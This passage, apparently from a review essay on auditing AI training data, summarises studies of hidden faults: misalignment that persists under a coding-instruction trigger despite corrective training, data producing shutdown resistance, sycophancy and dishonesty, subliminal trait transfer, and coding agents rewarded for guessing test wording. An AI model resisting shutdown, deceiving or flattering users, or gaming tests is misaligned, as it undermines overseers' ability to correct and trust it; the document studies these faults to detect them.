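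Post-training can also change what a model writes without removing what it learned earlier. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a language model before and after post-training. The researchers strengthened a pattern inside each version that corresponds to progressive advocacy. The version without post-training then wrote like an advocate, while the post-trained version still wrote balanced text. The researchers also scored how partisan each version's internal states were, and the score shifted by the same amount in both, but their method of calculating it guaranteed this. The difference in the text is better evidence that post-training weakened the link between the pattern and the words.

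*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how a correction can hide a fault. The researchers first trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on data that made them misbehave, then on increasing numbers of helpful and harmless conversations. On standard tests, the models misbehaved less as they saw more good examples. But when the researchers began with an instruction about coding, the misbehaviour persisted even after training on the largest number of good examples. Good examples from two different sources produced similar results.

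This bears on the dispute over whether to audit data or models. An auditor who ran only the standard tests might conclude that the good conversations had repaired the model. Knowing about the earlier data would give them a reason to test further. But a developer who relied on adding good data would also have been misled, because only a test of the finished model under the right conditions revealed the fault.

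### Repairing mislabelled preferences

Obi and colleagues found that workers had marked some bad answers as the better ones in Anthropic's public dataset of compared answers. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the same kind of data for such errors, then retrained a model to see whether fixing them helped.

Reading all 160,800 pairs would take too long, so they looked for labels that conflict with the labels on similar requests. For each pair they found 15 pairs with similar requests, showed these to a language model one at a time as examples, and measured

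shift = log P(label | example, pair) − log P(label | pair)

Suppose the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.6 on its own, but only 0.2 when given the workers' label for a similar pair. The shift is log 0.2 − log 0.6, or about −1.1 using natural logarithms, which suggests that the two labels disagree. A large positive shift can also reveal an error, because it often occurs when the model initially gave the recorded label a very low probability.

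The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each of the 8,500 most extreme pairs with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini labelled the extreme pair as flawed in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for pairs chosen at random. It identified 3,873 flawed pairs in all, including some in which workers had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

Song and colleagues then trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four versions of the data. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer labelled better in the test. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

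| Training data | All test pairs, original labels | Test set after repairs | The 142 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| 2,890 labels reversed, 974 pairs deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |
| 8,344 flagged pairs deleted without asking Gemini | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |

Repairing the labels raised overall accuracy by about half a point. On the 142 reversed pairs, deleting everything the first step had flagged produced the largest gain, five more correct answers (3.5 points), while repairing the labels produced only two more. The team trained each version from scratch only once, so these differences could easily be chance.

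A second experiment is more convincing. The team took a model that had finished most of its training and continued training it on either the unchanged or the repaired data, five times each. Every run with repaired data did better on the reversed pairs than every run with unchanged data, by 3.6 points on average.

None of the four versions was a control with the same number of pairs removed at random. Much of the evidence also depends on which answers Gemini judged better. When the team had two other language models judge the test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them and unanimously confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors that Gemini had found. Finally, a model that favours the better of two given answers may not write good ones, and the experiment did not measure whether the model treated users any better.

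### Correcting the tests for coding agents

Label errors are easier to prove when a computer can check them. Developers often train coding agents, models that write and edit software, by giving them a description of a bug and running hidden tests on the fix. The agent gets a reward if its fix passes, so the tests act as labels. A test can reject a good fix or accept a bad one.

One task required the agent to add a warning but did not specify the wording. The hidden test accepted only the exact sentence that the project's programmers had used. All eight attempts in one round added a warning. Two reproduced that sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. The agent was therefore learning to guess the wording as well as to repair software.

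In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. Claude and GPT language models judged every part of the tests that a repair had to pass. A model that suspected a fault had to write a reasonable alternative repair and show that the test rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspected faults without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

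The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of several sets of 512 tasks. The audited set matched the original in size and difficulty and shared 314 tasks with it. For comparison, the team also tried the common shortcut of dropping every task the model never solves, without checking why the model fails. The scores are the average percentages of new tasks solved on each of two tests.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
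|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without the tasks never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on the audited tasks produced gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original ones. The shortcut of dropping tasks the model never solves did not reliably help, because those tasks teach it almost nothing. The damage comes from tasks the model sometimes solves, where a faulty test rewards some good repairs and rejects others.

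Correcting the opposite error, accepting wrong repairs, had no clear effect. About a quarter of the repairs that passed were wrong, and the team wrote new tests that caught a quarter of these. An agent trained with the new tests scored about the same as before on the two public tests, but those may also accept wrong repairs, so they could not show whether the agent made fewer of them.

This is good evidence that auditing labels can make a model more skilful, but we can infer little from it about a model's values, because an agent that repairs more software may be no more honest or fair. Programmers with very different politics can also agree on whether a repair works, whereas auditors often cannot agree on labels for race or gender.

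### Predicting behaviour from the data

An auditor needs some idea of what a model will learn from a dataset, but this can be surprisingly hard to predict from reading it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier cases in which training on insecure computer code made models misbehave generally, and training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The paper also reports that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest, which its developer discovered only after releasing the model.

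To study the problem, researchers built a program that searches for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that have an unexpected effect on a model trained on them. It found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or acting distressed. One consists of everyday questions with no obvious connection to distress, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

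The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each one produced. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

| How the team counted a correct answer | Researchers | Best language model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the data produced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
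| Only the behaviour that the program had aimed for | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first measure because many datasets produced several behaviours at once. About two-thirds of them made models resist shutdown, so always answering "resists shutdown" would have scored about as well as the researchers did. The language model also gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour.

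These figures do not show how often auditors would misjudge ordinary data, because the program searched for datasets that surprise their readers. The datasets were also small, their effects were often modest, and some effects did not recur when the team trained a model again. But 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five other models the team tried, so most of the effects come from the data rather than from one unusual model.

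In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait. The data can be as simple as lists of numbers, and an auditor could read every number and find nothing to object to. Knowing the data's provenance, in this case which model generated the numbers, might be more useful than reading them.

Predictions improve when auditors can learn from earlier cases. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 questions of the form "Would training this model on this dataset noticeably increase this fault?" The faults included deception and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The researchers scored each forecaster by how often it ranked a case where the fault appeared above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

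Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. The team's method, which scored 0.80, combined a language model's reading of the dataset with how common each fault was after other training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it. A version without the dataset reading scored 0.74, so reading the data helped, but much of the success came from knowing which faults are common.

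### Filtering by predicted behaviour

Chen and colleagues next used their forecasts to decide which examples to delete. They started with 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection for post-training, and prepared four versions:

- all 1,000 conversations
- 500 chosen at random
- 891 left after a language model removed examples it considered harmful
- 756 left after a language model did the same with the forecasts in front of it.

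The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each version of the data. Another language model tried to provoke bad behaviour from each trained model in conversations of up to 30 turns, and rated it from 1 to 10, where a lower score is better. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before this training. It scored 2.95 after training on all the conversations, 3.04 on the random half, 2.94 with ordinary filtering and 2.91 with filtering by forecast.

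After accounting for similarity among results for the same fault, the team claims an advantage for filtering by forecast only over the random half. The difference was 0.12 points, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.25. Filtering by forecast was not clearly better than ordinary filtering or leaving the data alone, and it had no visible benefit in shorter conversations. The random half had also lost about twice as many examples as the filtered version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing which examples to remove.

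The team used a multiple-choice test to compare filtering by forecast with deleting the same number of conversations at random. Filtering by forecast worked better for two models and worse for GPT-4.1, and a fourth model showed too little misbehaviour to compare. UltraChat probably contains little that needs removing. When the researchers mixed in 10% of sycophantic business advice, training after filtering by forecast added 26% less misbehaviour in one model and 59% less in another. A content audit therefore seems most useful when the data contain a substantial fault.

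### Evidence for each kind of audit

The evidence is best for audits that look for label errors. Zhang and colleagues could prove most errors by running code, matched their training sets in size and difficulty, and repeated each run, but they found gains of only a few percentage points of skill. Song and colleagues found smaller and less certain gains for preferences, where people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

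The results of content audits depend heavily on the remedy. Blurring faces did little harm to the model's performance, and balancing pictures reduced some biases but did not make the model fair. Adding text about well-behaved AIs changed a model far more than removing text about AI did, so an auditor who recommends only deletions may be recommending the weaker remedy.

The evidence is thinnest for audits of categories, although most of the argument about politics is about categories. None of these experiments revised a disputed set of categories after an audit and then compared the resulting models. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 127 made fairly little difference to what a network learned, but that experiment measured accuracy on other tasks, not how a model treats people.

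If the makers of the imaginary StreetFaces dataset restored the 900 photographs their workers disagreed on and added a third label, "unclear", the shop cameras might, for example, stop misclassifying some customers, or they might apply the new label mostly to women with short hair. To find out, the company would have to train a model on each version of the dataset and compare the models' mistakes on customers who had said how they describe themselves.

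| Experiment | Kind of fault | Change to the data | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Content (privacy) | Blurred faces | Original pictures | Accuracy fell by 0.4 points |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Content (balance) | Removed about 10% of examples to balance gender and jobs | Unbalanced data | Both biases fell; accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77% to 77.5% with a newer design and filtered captions |
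| Tice and colleagues | Content | Replaced text about AI | Unfiltered text | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% before post-training, and from 35% to 31% after it |
| Tice and colleagues | Content | Added text about well-behaved AIs | Unfiltered text | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% before post-training, and from 35% to 13% after it |
| Chen and colleagues | Content | Deleted 24% of conversations by forecast | A random half; all conversations | 0.12 points better than the random half on a ten-point scale; no clear difference from all conversations |
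| Song and colleagues | Label errors | Reversed 2,890 preferences and deleted 974 pairs | Unchanged pairs | Agreement with the test labels rose by 0.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Label errors | Repaired or replaced tasks with faulty tests | Original tasks of equal number and difficulty | Coding scores rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points |
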